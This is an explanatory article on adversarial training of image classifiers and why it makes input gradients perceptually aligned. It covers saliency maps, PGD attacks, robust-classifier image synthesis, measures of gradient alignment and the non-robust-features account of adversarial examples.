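# Perceptually aligned gradients from adversarial training and their use in debugging image models

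## What are input gradients and adversarial training?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "container ship". Its input gradient is the list of derivatives of a score (or of the loss, a measure of error) with respect to each pixel of the input. Each derivative shows whether a small change to that pixel would raise or lower the score, and how quickly. If a classifier is trained only for accuracy on ordinary images, its input gradient looks mostly like static when drawn as a picture. Adversarial training trains the classifier on images altered to fool it, and the resulting gradient tends to follow edges and other details that people recognise. Researchers call such a gradient perceptually aligned, and some use it in debugging to find out why a model mislabels particular images.

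### From pixels to a loss

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each pixel of a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255 (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual input size, therefore has 150,528 values. Listed in one column, these values form a vector *x*, which is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Programs often divide the values by 255 first, so that they run from 0 to 1.

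The network passes *x* through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last list before the class scores is the representation, written *R(x)* in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). It is far shorter than the image, with 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50, a network used in many experiments on this subject. The final layer is linear. For each class *c*, it multiplies every entry of the representation by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a class score, or logit, *S_c(x)*.

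Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The loss measures how wrong the model is about an image whose correct class is *y*. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log *P_y*. A model that gives the correct class a 90% probability has a loss of about 0.1 on that image, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of about 2.3.

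### Two gradients from one calculation

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The images stay fixed, and after each batch the training program slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The input gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, computes both gradients. The input gradient has one entry for each value in the image, so a program can display it as an image. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) credits Drucker and LeCun with the term, in 1991.

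A three-pixel classifier shows what the numbers mean. Suppose that it looks at three grey values between 0 and 1 and computes a cat score

$$S(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 0.1$$

while the score for "not cat" is always 0. For the image (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) the cat score is 0.1, and softmax gives "cat" a probability of 52%. The derivative of the score with respect to the first pixel is 2, with respect to the second −1, and with respect to the third 0.5. So the input gradient is (2, −1, 0.5), which is just the list of weights, and it is the same for every image. Now take a small step along it, adding 0.1 times the gradient to the image. The new image is (0.4, 0.5, 0.45). The score rises by 0.1 × (2² + 1² + 0.5²) = 0.525, to 0.625, and the probability of "cat" rises to 65%.

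In a deep network the score is not linear in the pixels, so the input gradient differs from image to image and predicts the effect of small steps only. It also matters which quantity one differentiates. The chain rule gives, for the cross-entropy loss,

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_c P_c \nabla_x S_c - \nabla_x S_y$$

A step along the loss gradient therefore lowers the correct class's score and raises the other classes' scores, each in proportion to the probability the model assigns it. When the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, the two terms almost cancel and the loss gradient shrinks towards zero, even if the score gradients are large.

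### Saliency maps and their noise

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended the three-pixel reasoning to deep networks. They argued that near a given image, the class score is approximately a linear function of the pixels, and that the weights of this function are the input gradient. Large entries mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. To draw a saliency map, they took the absolute value of each entry and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. The maps carried information about where the object was. In a 2013 localisation contest, boxes derived from them missed the object in 46.4% of test images with five guesses allowed, against 29.9% for the winner, though the network was trained only on image labels, without any boxes.

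Up close, however, the maps are messy, with bright pixels scattered over the background and derivatives that switch sign between neighbouring pixels. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) wrote that nobody could tell in advance whether this speckle accurately described the network or was something more superficial. They conjectured that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. When they gradually changed one image by a small amount in a random direction, the derivatives at a single pixel changed a great deal, even though the start and end images looked identical and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Averaging the maps of about 50 noisy copies of an image gave a cleaner map, as one would expect if much of the speckle were local fluctuation.

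Part of the noise comes from the design of the network. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced much of the fine-grained pattern to max-pooling, a step that shrinks a grid of activations by keeping only the largest value in each small block. When the gradient is computed backward through this step, the whole derivative goes to the position that held the largest value and none goes to the others, which leaves a checkerboard. A similar pattern built up in an untrained ResNet-50, and replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced it. They also found that a gradient stripped of its finest detail predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the full gradient did, so much of what looks like noise adds little to the prediction. But pooling cannot be the whole cause, because adversarial training changes how the gradient looks without changing the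 architecture.

Gradient maps, whether clean or noisy, can also miss important features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a feature can matter a great deal to a prediction and still get a gradient near zero if the score is locally flat. For example, once a wheel has pushed the score for "truck" up to a plateau, making the wheel slightly darker barely changes the score, even though removing it might change the score a lot. The input gradient measures sensitivity to small edits, which may differ from how much the model relies on a feature.

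### Adversarial examples

A small step against the gradient of a class score lowers that score and may change the label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its predicted class, and found changes too slight for people to see. These altered images are adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly by an optimised perturbation so that a model misclassifies them.

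"Slightly" needs a measure, and the literature mostly uses two. For a perturbation δ, a list of changes to the pixel values, they are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The l2 norm is ordinary distance, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm an attack may use. Under an l-infinity budget of 4/255, common for ImageNet (a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes), an attacker can change every value by up to 4 of the 255 steps. Under an l2 budget, an attacker can concentrate the change in a few values or spread it across many. With ε = 1, the attacker can take a single colour value from black to full brightness, or move all 150,528 values by about two-thirds of one step each.

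The best attack also depends on the norm. For the three-pixel classifier with a budget of 0.1, the best l-infinity attack moves every pixel by the full 0.1, each against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, from 0.1 to −0.25, and flips the label to "not cat". The best l2 attack changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, again against its sign, so the first pixel changes most and the score falls by about 0.23.

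Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the combined effect of small input changes grows with the size of the image. Suppose a linear classifier has 150,528 inputs and each weight has magnitude 0.01. Moving every input by a single step of 1/255 in the worst direction shifts the score by 5.9, enough to overturn a confident prediction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.015. Goodfellow et al. used this reasoning to propose the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that adds ε times the sign of the loss gradient to the image.

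They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because these networks, too, behave almost linearly. That claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided the input space into regions where a network is exactly linear, and found that images and their adversarial versions lie in different regions. Moving in the attack direction also crossed more region boundaries than moving in a random direction. The combined effect of many small changes explains why linear models fail, but it is at best a partial explanation for deep networks.

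### Training on the worst case

The obvious remedy is to train on the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their one-step attack made a network misclassify 89.4% of test images before this training, and 17.9% after training on a mixture of clean and attacked digits. Training with random noise of the same size only reduced the error rate to 86.2%, so the improvement came from choosing the worst direction.

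Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in the form that most later work uses. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

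The inner maximization is an attack that finds the perturbation within the budget that increases the loss most. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. A robust model is one whose predictions resist small worst-case perturbations, usually because it was trained this way. A standard model is one trained only for accuracy on unperturbed data.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, PGD is used here to increase the loss. For an l-infinity budget, it works as follows.

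1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each value of the training image a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of this altered image, holding the weights fixed.
3. Move every value by a step of size α, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient.
4. Project: wherever a value has ended up more than ε from the original, put it back at the limit, and keep it within the valid range of pixel values.
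5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights on the final image with its original, correct label.

As a formula, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

where Π stands for the projection. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps, on the 0-to-255 scale. A pixel value of 100 might start at 105, go to 107, then to 109, and come straight back to 108. For an l2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens the whole perturbation if it has grown longer than ε.

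Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the true worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around single images. They found many different maxima with nearly the same loss, which suggests that much worse perturbations are hard to find by following gradients, though they could still exist. A single step is not enough at larger budgets, because networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle only the images those attacks produced, and PGD still fooled them.

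Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so seven attack steps multiply the computation for training by roughly eight. Three steps are common on ImageNet, making the factor about four. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) describes seven l2-robust ImageNet networks trained this way for 90 epochs (passes through the data), with a step size of two-thirds of ε.

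Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 30 robust ImageNet models, none newer than 2024, with standard models of the same architecture and found a mean accuracy loss of 8.5 percentage points. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some of this loss may be unavoidable, because an attacker can reverse some of the features that make a standard model accurate.

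Adversarially trained models are still vulnerable to attack. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) examined four strong robust ImageNet models. The models score between 71.0% and 79.7% on clean images, and between 42.2% and 62.3% under a strong battery of attacks with a budget of 4/255.

### Debugging an image model

A trained network has millions of weights rather than lines of code to check, and its mistakes usually come from what it learned from the training data. If most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model may learn to use grass as evidence for "cow" and fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Grass is a spurious feature here because it often appears with the class in the data but is not part of what defines it. In this literature, debugging means finding which features drive a model's errors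 so that someone can change the data or the training, for example by adding photographs of cows on sand or correcting wrong labels.

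## What do the gradients of adversarially trained models look like?

A standard classifier's input gradient is so noisy that it is close to impossible to tell from it which features drive the model's errors. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues noticed that adversarial training removes much of this noise. Their paper was mainly about the accuracy lost in making models robust, and the gradient images appeared in a later section on unexpected benefits.

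### The first pictures

They trained standard and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a cut-down ImageNet with broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "insect" instead of fine-grained ones. The l2 budgets for adversarial training were 1.5 on MNIST, 0.314 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on Restricted ImageNet, for pixel values from 0 to 1. These budgets are small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, 0.314 changes each colour value by about 1.5 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

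Tsipras and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and plotted it with almost no processing. For colour images, they clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the rest to a displayable range. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while in the robust networks' gradients, the entries with large magnitudes followed edges and other parts of the object that a person would look at. Earlier researchers had needed more elaborate techniques to get legible pictures from standard networks, so it was notable that a raw gradient could be legible.

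Tsipras and colleagues tested where many steps along the gradient lead by running PGD on test images with a budget of 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on Restricted ImageNet, which were 15 and 40 times the budgets used in training. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 40 changes every colour value by about 26 on the 0–255 scale, which is easily visible. The attack raised the loss on the correct class without targeting another. With a standard network, the result looked like the original photograph with added noise, but with a robust network it often took on recognisable features of another class and looked like a picture of something else.

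At this size the altered images are no longer adversarial examples in the strict sense, since a person might also give them a new label. Oddly, training against changes nobody can see determines what happens when the changes are 40 times larger. Blending the original with the altered image, pixel by pixel, also gave plausible in-between pictures. They resembled blends made with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a second network that is trained to detect its fakes. Tsipras and colleagues conjectured that the resemblance arises because both kinds of training solve a min-max problem, but they called their experiments "only exploratory".

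Others had seen such effects earlier. As Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) had trained classifiers of digits and characters with a penalty on the input gradient, which made the gradients more legible and made adversarial examples aimed at a chosen class resemble that class. In a 2015 talk, Goodfellow had reported a similar resemblance on MNIST for an older type of classifier, built from radial basis functions and trained without any robust training.

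### A classifier as an image editor

Following the gradient away from one class can produce another, and one can also choose the target class. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras et al., 2019) does this by using PGD to lower the loss for the chosen class. The researchers adversarially trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on each dataset with default settings, then applied the same basic procedure to several tasks that normally require specialised models. The tasks differ mainly in the starting image and in how far the edit may go.

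To generate a new image of class *y*, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Compute the average of the training images of class *y*, and the covariance of their pixels.
2. Draw a random starting image from the normal distribution with that average and covariance. The result is a blur in colours typical of the class.
3. Run PGD on this image to lower the loss for class *y*, staying within a set l2 distance of the start.

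In symbols,

$$x = \arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

The random start provides the variety, because gradient steps from a fixed start would give the same picture every time.

On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images beat those of BigGAN, then the leading generator, on one measure but did much worse on another. The Inception Score is higher when a separate, standard classifier labels the images confidently and the images cover many classes. The robust classifier's images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN's and 331.9 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images inside that same standard classifier, and lower is better. The robust classifier got 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explained the mismatch by noting that their images are in effect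 adversarial examples, which tend to fool other networks too, so a second classifier may label them confidently whether or not they look right. That makes FID the better guide. On CIFAR-10 the robust classifier also had the lower Inception Score, with 7.5 against BigGAN's 9.22. Still, it is surprising that the ImageNet classifier could produce recognisable images of its classes at all, given that it was only 45% accurate.

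For inpainting, which fills in a missing region, the edit has to leave the rest of the image alone. Let *m* be a mask that is 1 inside the hole and 0 elsewhere. The objective is

$$\min_{x'} \; L(x', y) + \lambda\,\|(x-x')\odot(1-m)\|_2$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so that the second term charges for every change outside the hole. The method needs the class label, but the classifier can usually predict it from the damaged image. Some reconstructions differed from the original, though these too tended to look plausible.

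Super-resolution enlarges a small image by repeating its pixels, then adjusts the result to raise the model's score for the image's class, while staying close to the enlarged image. On Restricted ImageNet photographs shrunk eightfold, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures closeness to the original, was 21.53, slightly higher than the 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard smooth enlargement method. The images also looked sharper, mostly in the parts that matter for the class.

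Translation changes a picture from one collection so that it would fit another. Santurkar and colleagues trained robust classifiers to separate horses from zebras, apples from oranges, and summer scenes from winter ones, then changed each image to raise the score of the opposite class. Unlike some translation methods, this one needs no matched pairs of photographs. But it can only add what the classifier has learned. The translations failed when they trained a horse-and-zebra classifier under an l-infinity budget, and they attributed such failures to tasks so easy that a model can rely on backgrounds instead of animals. This is a defect for making pictures but promising for debugging, since an edit that alters the savannah and leaves the horse alone would suggest that the classifier has learned a spurious feature.

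### Looking inside the representation

A class score combines many features. In the September 2019 version of their paper, Engstrom and colleagues applied the same kind of optimisation to the representation, whose entries they could match or raise one at a time. They mainly used l2-robust ResNet-50 networks trained on Restricted ImageNet and found nearly the same results on full ImageNet.

Their first experiment was representation inversion. It takes a source image *x*₁ and changes it until its representation matches that of a target image *x*₂:

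$$\min_{\delta} \; \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

With a standard network, it is easy to match the representation of *x*₂ almost exactly, but the image hardly changes from *x*₁. Two images that look nothing alike to a person can therefore have nearly identical final-layer representations. With a robust network, the result looks like *x*₂ whatever the source image, though some details differ. Exact recovery would be too much to expect because the representation is much shorter than the image.

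This effect extends well beyond what adversarial training guarantees, which is that small perturbations have little effect. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by limiting how far the edit could move from *x*₁. A small move brought the standard network's representation close to the target, but the robust network's came close only when the allowed distance was much larger than the budget used in training. Even under tight limits, some features of the target image began to appear. Inversion also worked for images from classes that the network had never seen, and for structured random patterns. Inverting a blend of two representations produced a plausible intermediate image without the double-exposure look of blended pixels.

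Direct feature visualisation asks what a single entry of the representation detects. Starting from an image or from noise, it raises entry *i* as far as it will go:

$$\max_{\delta} \; R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

In a standard network, optimising the image easily raises the entry, but the picture either stays close to its starting point or fills with abstract patterns. Other researchers had addressed this by adding constraints, such as randomly shifting and rotating the image during optimisation or allowing only natural-looking images. Engstrom and colleagues objected that one can then no longer tell which parts of the picture come from the model. Even with the constraints, the entries of a standard network's last layer rarely corresponded to anything nameable. In the robust network, raising a given entry produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting photographs and from noise, with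 no constraint added. Engstrom and colleagues also found that pattern in the test photographs that activated the entry most strongly. This is stronger evidence, because those photographs had not been optimised.

Feature addition uses the same objective but stops early. It starts from a photograph and raises the chosen entry only until it exceeds every other entry in the representation, which leaves most of the picture intact. Engstrom and colleagues used it to add "stripes" and "red limbs" to animals. The stopping rule is a heuristic, and people looked at the pictures before naming the features. Santurkar and colleagues used the same idea to build a paint tool, in which a mask confines the new feature, such as grass or sky, to a chosen region. In the first version of their paper, Engstrom and colleagues also inspected single decisions, which is closer to debugging.

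### Three things under one name

By late 2019 these results had a common name, "perceptually aligned gradients". In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) used it for models where repeatedly editing an image by gradient ascent on a class score makes the image resemble that class. Others use the term for the legible single gradients that Tsipras and colleagues drew, and readers may also confuse it with the cleaned-up maps that methods like SmoothGrad produce. These are three separate properties, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

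A single gradient that highlights the relevant region of an image shows where the score is sensitive. In a photo of a bird on a branch, people judge the gradient by whether the entries largest in magnitude fall on the bird rather than the branch. But editing the image also depends on the signs of the entries and how they combine across pixels, so a gradient can outline the bird perfectly without showing which pixel changes would turn it into a frog.

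Image generation tests the result of following the gradient over a long distance. Kaur and colleagues made each of their images by taking 300 steps within an l2 budget of 40, recomputing the gradient at every step. The finished image therefore reflects the model's behaviour along the whole path, most of which is far from the original photograph. It can contain a convincing dog even if no single gradient along the way looks like one. It can also have realistic parts that don't form a correct whole, as with their synthetic solar dish, which consisted of several overlapping dishes.

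SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, which sharpens the map without changing the model. The clean map describes the model's average behaviour near the image, and the gradient at the image itself may still be noisy. Kaur and colleagues also averaged gradients, over 20 noisy copies per step, because they were studying randomized smoothing. In that method the classifier itself is an average over noisy copies, so the averaged gradient estimates the one they wanted to follow. Using one copy instead of 20 made their images only slightly less developed. When a paper shows a clean map, it matters whether the gradients were averaged, and whether the averaging is part of the model or was only used to display the map.

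### Measuring alignment

Most of the early evidence consists of pictures that the researchers judged themselves. Santurkar and colleagues reported scores for their generated images, but these measure the final images, not the gradients. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes robust models' representations only as "seemingly closer to our human intuitions". It treats this as unconfirmed, while noting that much research already relied on it.

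Measuring alignment requires defining what the gradient should align with. Etmann and colleagues (2019) chose the image itself and measured how closely the gradient's direction matches that of the vector of pixel values. *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen, 2020) argues that this is the wrong target. The lower halves of a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 5 look similar, so a good explanation of what distinguishes them should mark only the upper half, whereas a gradient that copied the image would highlight the whole digit.

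They proposed comparing the gradient with the shortest edit that turns the image into a member of the other class. Writing this edit as Δ*x*, their measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{\langle \Delta x,\; \nabla_x L\rangle}{\|\Delta x\|_2\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the loss gradient points in the same direction as the shortest edit, and 0 means that the two are at right angles. For 784-pixel images, the size of MNIST digits, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04.

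Nobody knows the shortest edit for real photographs, so Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained a generator to approximate it. The generator changes the image, a second network scores whether the result could belong to the other class, and a penalty keeps the change small. They tested the generator on two artificial datasets where the shortest edit is known: points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, and pictures of a large or a small square. The generator's edits were good but imperfect approximations, with cosines of 0.87 and 0.89 to the true ones.

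They then compared standard training, adversarial training, and standard training with an added loss term that directly rewards alignment. The table gives the average alignment over five runs.

| Dataset | Standard | Adversarially trained | Trained with alignment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric spheres | 0.659 | 0.851 | 0.886 |
| Large and small squares | 0.026 | 0.222 | 0.926 |
| MNIST, 3 against 5 | 0.171 | 0.345 | 0.678 |
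| Chest X-rays, with and without lung disease | 0.016 | 0.081 | 0.163 |

Adversarial training raised the alignment on every dataset, doubling it on the digits and multiplying it by five on the X-rays, but the robust gradients still pointed far from the direction of the shortest edit. Cosines of 0.345 and 0.081 correspond to angles of about 70 and 85 degrees. The X-ray result is also weak because all the X-ray models were only about 65% accurate. With Etmann's measure, the robust models again scored higher than the standard ones, but the values on the images were even smaller, for example 0.040 on the digits.

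Alignment also did not track robustness exactly. The models trained with the penalty had the highest alignment on every dataset, but on the three image datasets the adversarially trained models withstood larger l-infinity attacks. So alignment does not capture everything that adversarial training does for robustness.

Anyone can compute this measure in the same way, but it works only for two classes at a time and judges gradients against another network's edits. The result supports the claim that robust models' gradients point more directly towards the other class, which is relevant to using them for editing. It is weaker evidence about whether people can interpret the gradients, because no person rated them in these experiments.

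### Use in image generators

Another way to test the gradient is to use it in a task and ask people to judge the results. Robust classifiers did not replace dedicated image generators, but researchers have used them to assist those generators. Diffusion models make an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. To steer this process towards a chosen class, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) added a classifier's gradient at every step. This is the gradient of log *p*(*y* | *x_t*, *t*), the log-probability of the chosen class *y* given the half-finished image *x_t* at step *t*. Their classifier was not adversarially trained.

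Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, replaced the classifier that guides diffusion with a robust one. Images are very noisy for most of the diffusion process, which made off-the-shelf robust classifiers unsuitable, so they trained a new one on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. For each training image, they picked a diffusion step at random, added the matching amount of noise, and attacked the noisy image with up to seven steps of PGD under an l2 budget of 0.5. They stopped each attack as soon as the classifier got the image wrong, because full attacks on very noisy images would have been too hard for the network early in training. Viewed side by side, the robust classifier's gradients showed more of the object and less noise than the original classifier's.

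Replacing the ordinary classifier with the robust one had a modest effect on the generated images. The diffusion model had an FID of 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with the ordinary classifier, and 2.85 with the robust one, so most of the benefit came from using any classifier. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, rose from 0.78 with the ordinary classifier to 0.82 with the robust one. Recall, which measures how much of the variety of real images the generator covers, fell from 0.59 to 0.56.

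Kawar and colleagues also had people compare 200 pairs of generated images, with both images in a pair made from the same class and random noise. About 25 evaluators per pair chose the image that was more realistic and closer to its description. More evaluators favoured the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs, and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. The margin is narrower across individual answers, at 40.4% to 32.4%, with the rest undecided. This is better evidence than a researcher's own impression, but the evaluators judged finished images rather than gradients.

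*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Bojan Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier to correct flow models, which turn noise into an image by following a learned field of directions. The field is never perfect, so the path from noise ends slightly off target. Bojan and colleagues ran the field backwards from real photographs and recorded the points along the way. If the field is reversible, as they assume, any of these points would lead back to a real photograph. They adversarially trained the classifier to tell points on the backward paths from points on the forward ones. During generation, its gradient nudges the half-made image towards the backward paths.

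On CIFAR-10, one such correction lowered the FID of their main flow model from 4.34 to 3.57, and five lowered it to 3.47. Each correction takes two extra network evaluations, on top of 40 for the flow. Without corrections, the same flow model needed about 134 evaluations to reach 3.58. When Bojan and colleagues left out the adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and further corrections no longer brought steady improvement. A person could not name the two classes in this case, so the method needs a gradient that gives a reliable direction for editing, whether or not anyone can interpret it. A network trained to estimate the direction in which images become more probable did better than the robust classifier, reaching an FID of 3.37, and Bojan and colleagues used only that network for the larger experiment on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels.

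## Why does training against attacks change what the gradient shows?

Adversarial training requires the network only to label attacked images correctly, and nothing in the objective concerns how the gradient looks. Tsipras and colleagues argue that legible gradients appear anyway because people ignore the tiny changes an attacker is allowed to make, so a network that has learned to ignore them too should respond to more of what people respond to. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain what the network responds to instead, or why a standard network would respond to invisible details.

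### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

To show why a standard network might do so, Tsipras and colleagues made up a simple classification problem. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of 10,001 numbers. The first number equals *y* with probability *p* = 0.95 and −*y* otherwise. The other *d* = 10,000 numbers come from a normal distribution with mean η*y* and variance 1. With η = 0.03, each of these is almost useless alone because its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

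Their average, however, has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations. A classifier that uses this sign is right on about 99.9% of examples, compared with 95% for one that uses only the first number. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours the weak features.

Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to ε = 0.06. Shifting each weak feature against the label moves its mean from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, as if the example belonged to the other class. The averaging classifier is then right about 0.1% of the time. The same attack moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign, so the classifier that uses only this feature is still right 95% of the time.

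The gradient of the average is 1/10,000 in each of the 10,000 coordinates it averages and zero in the first coordinate. The gradient of the other score is 1 in the first coordinate and zero everywhere else. If the coordinates were pixels, the average's gradient would look like a faint tint over the whole image, and the other gradient would look like a single bright dot. In a real photograph, the useful weights would differ in sign from pixel to pixel, so the tint would look like speckle. Both gradients correctly show what their classifiers use. On this account, at least some of the noise in a standard network's gradient accurately shows the many weak features the network uses.

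Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces the trade-off in this problem. A classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − *t* has accuracy of at most 19*t* under this attack, so 99% clean accuracy means at most 19% under attack. They also proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier gives 95% accuracy both on clean data and under attack, though this proof requires slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 0.04 for this *d*). Linear classifiers for handwritten 5s and 7s behaved similarly. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier.

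But the toy problem doesn't explain why people should recognise the strong feature, which is just a number that is hard to flip. To explain that, we also have to assume that the features in photographs that survive small attacks are mostly ones people can see.

### Learning from images with wrong labels

If this account is right, real photographs should contain features that predict the class well but that an attacker can easily reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for them. They define a feature *f* as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of *y f(x)* is positive. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

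$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

In the toy problem, the strong feature has a correlation of 0.90 before the attack and 0.84 after it. Each weak feature's correlation goes from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the feature useful but non-robust.

Nobody can list the features of a photograph like this, so Ilyas and colleagues tested for them indirectly.

1. Take a training image, say of a bird, and choose another class, say "cat".
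2. Run PGD against a standard network, within an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, to make the network label the image "cat".
3. Put the altered image in a new training set with the label "cat". To a person it is still a bird with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on this set alone, in the standard way, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

With randomly chosen target classes, the new network scored 63.3% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. In a harder version, every image of a class got the same wrong label, so all birds were labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible birds would call real birds cats and score close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% in the harder version, compared with 96.6% for the original data.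 The perturbations must therefore carry information about the target class that also holds for normal photographs.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. They rebuilt each training image by representation inversion on a robust network, starting from a different, randomly chosen image. Each rebuilt image contains the features that the robust network uses, and anything else left over from the starting image has no systematic relation to the label. They then trained a new network on these "robustified" images without attacks. As a control, they built another dataset the same way from a standard network's representation. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

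| Training | Clean images | l2 attack, ε = 0.25 | l2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing the data alone gave a network considerable robustness, although much less than adversarial training did. The control makes it unlikely that the rebuilding process itself produced the robustness, and networks with other architectures gave the same results. The method isn't a substitute for adversarial training, because building the dataset requires first training a robust network.

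Some adversarial examples are just errors. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network but from which a new network can't learn to classify well. Other adversarial examples rely on non-robust features, which are useful for predicting labels. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that these features did poorly in kinds of training that use no labels, such as filling in masked parts of an image, while robust features carried over well. They concluded that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that suit one type of training. This narrows the claim made by Ilyas and colleagues, but it makes little difference for a gradient, because an ordinary classifier trains on labels, and if it uses a shortcut, an accurate gradient will include it.

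Ilyas and colleagues conclude that if a standard network relies on patterns people can't see, an explanation of it that shows only recognisable patterns is incomplete.

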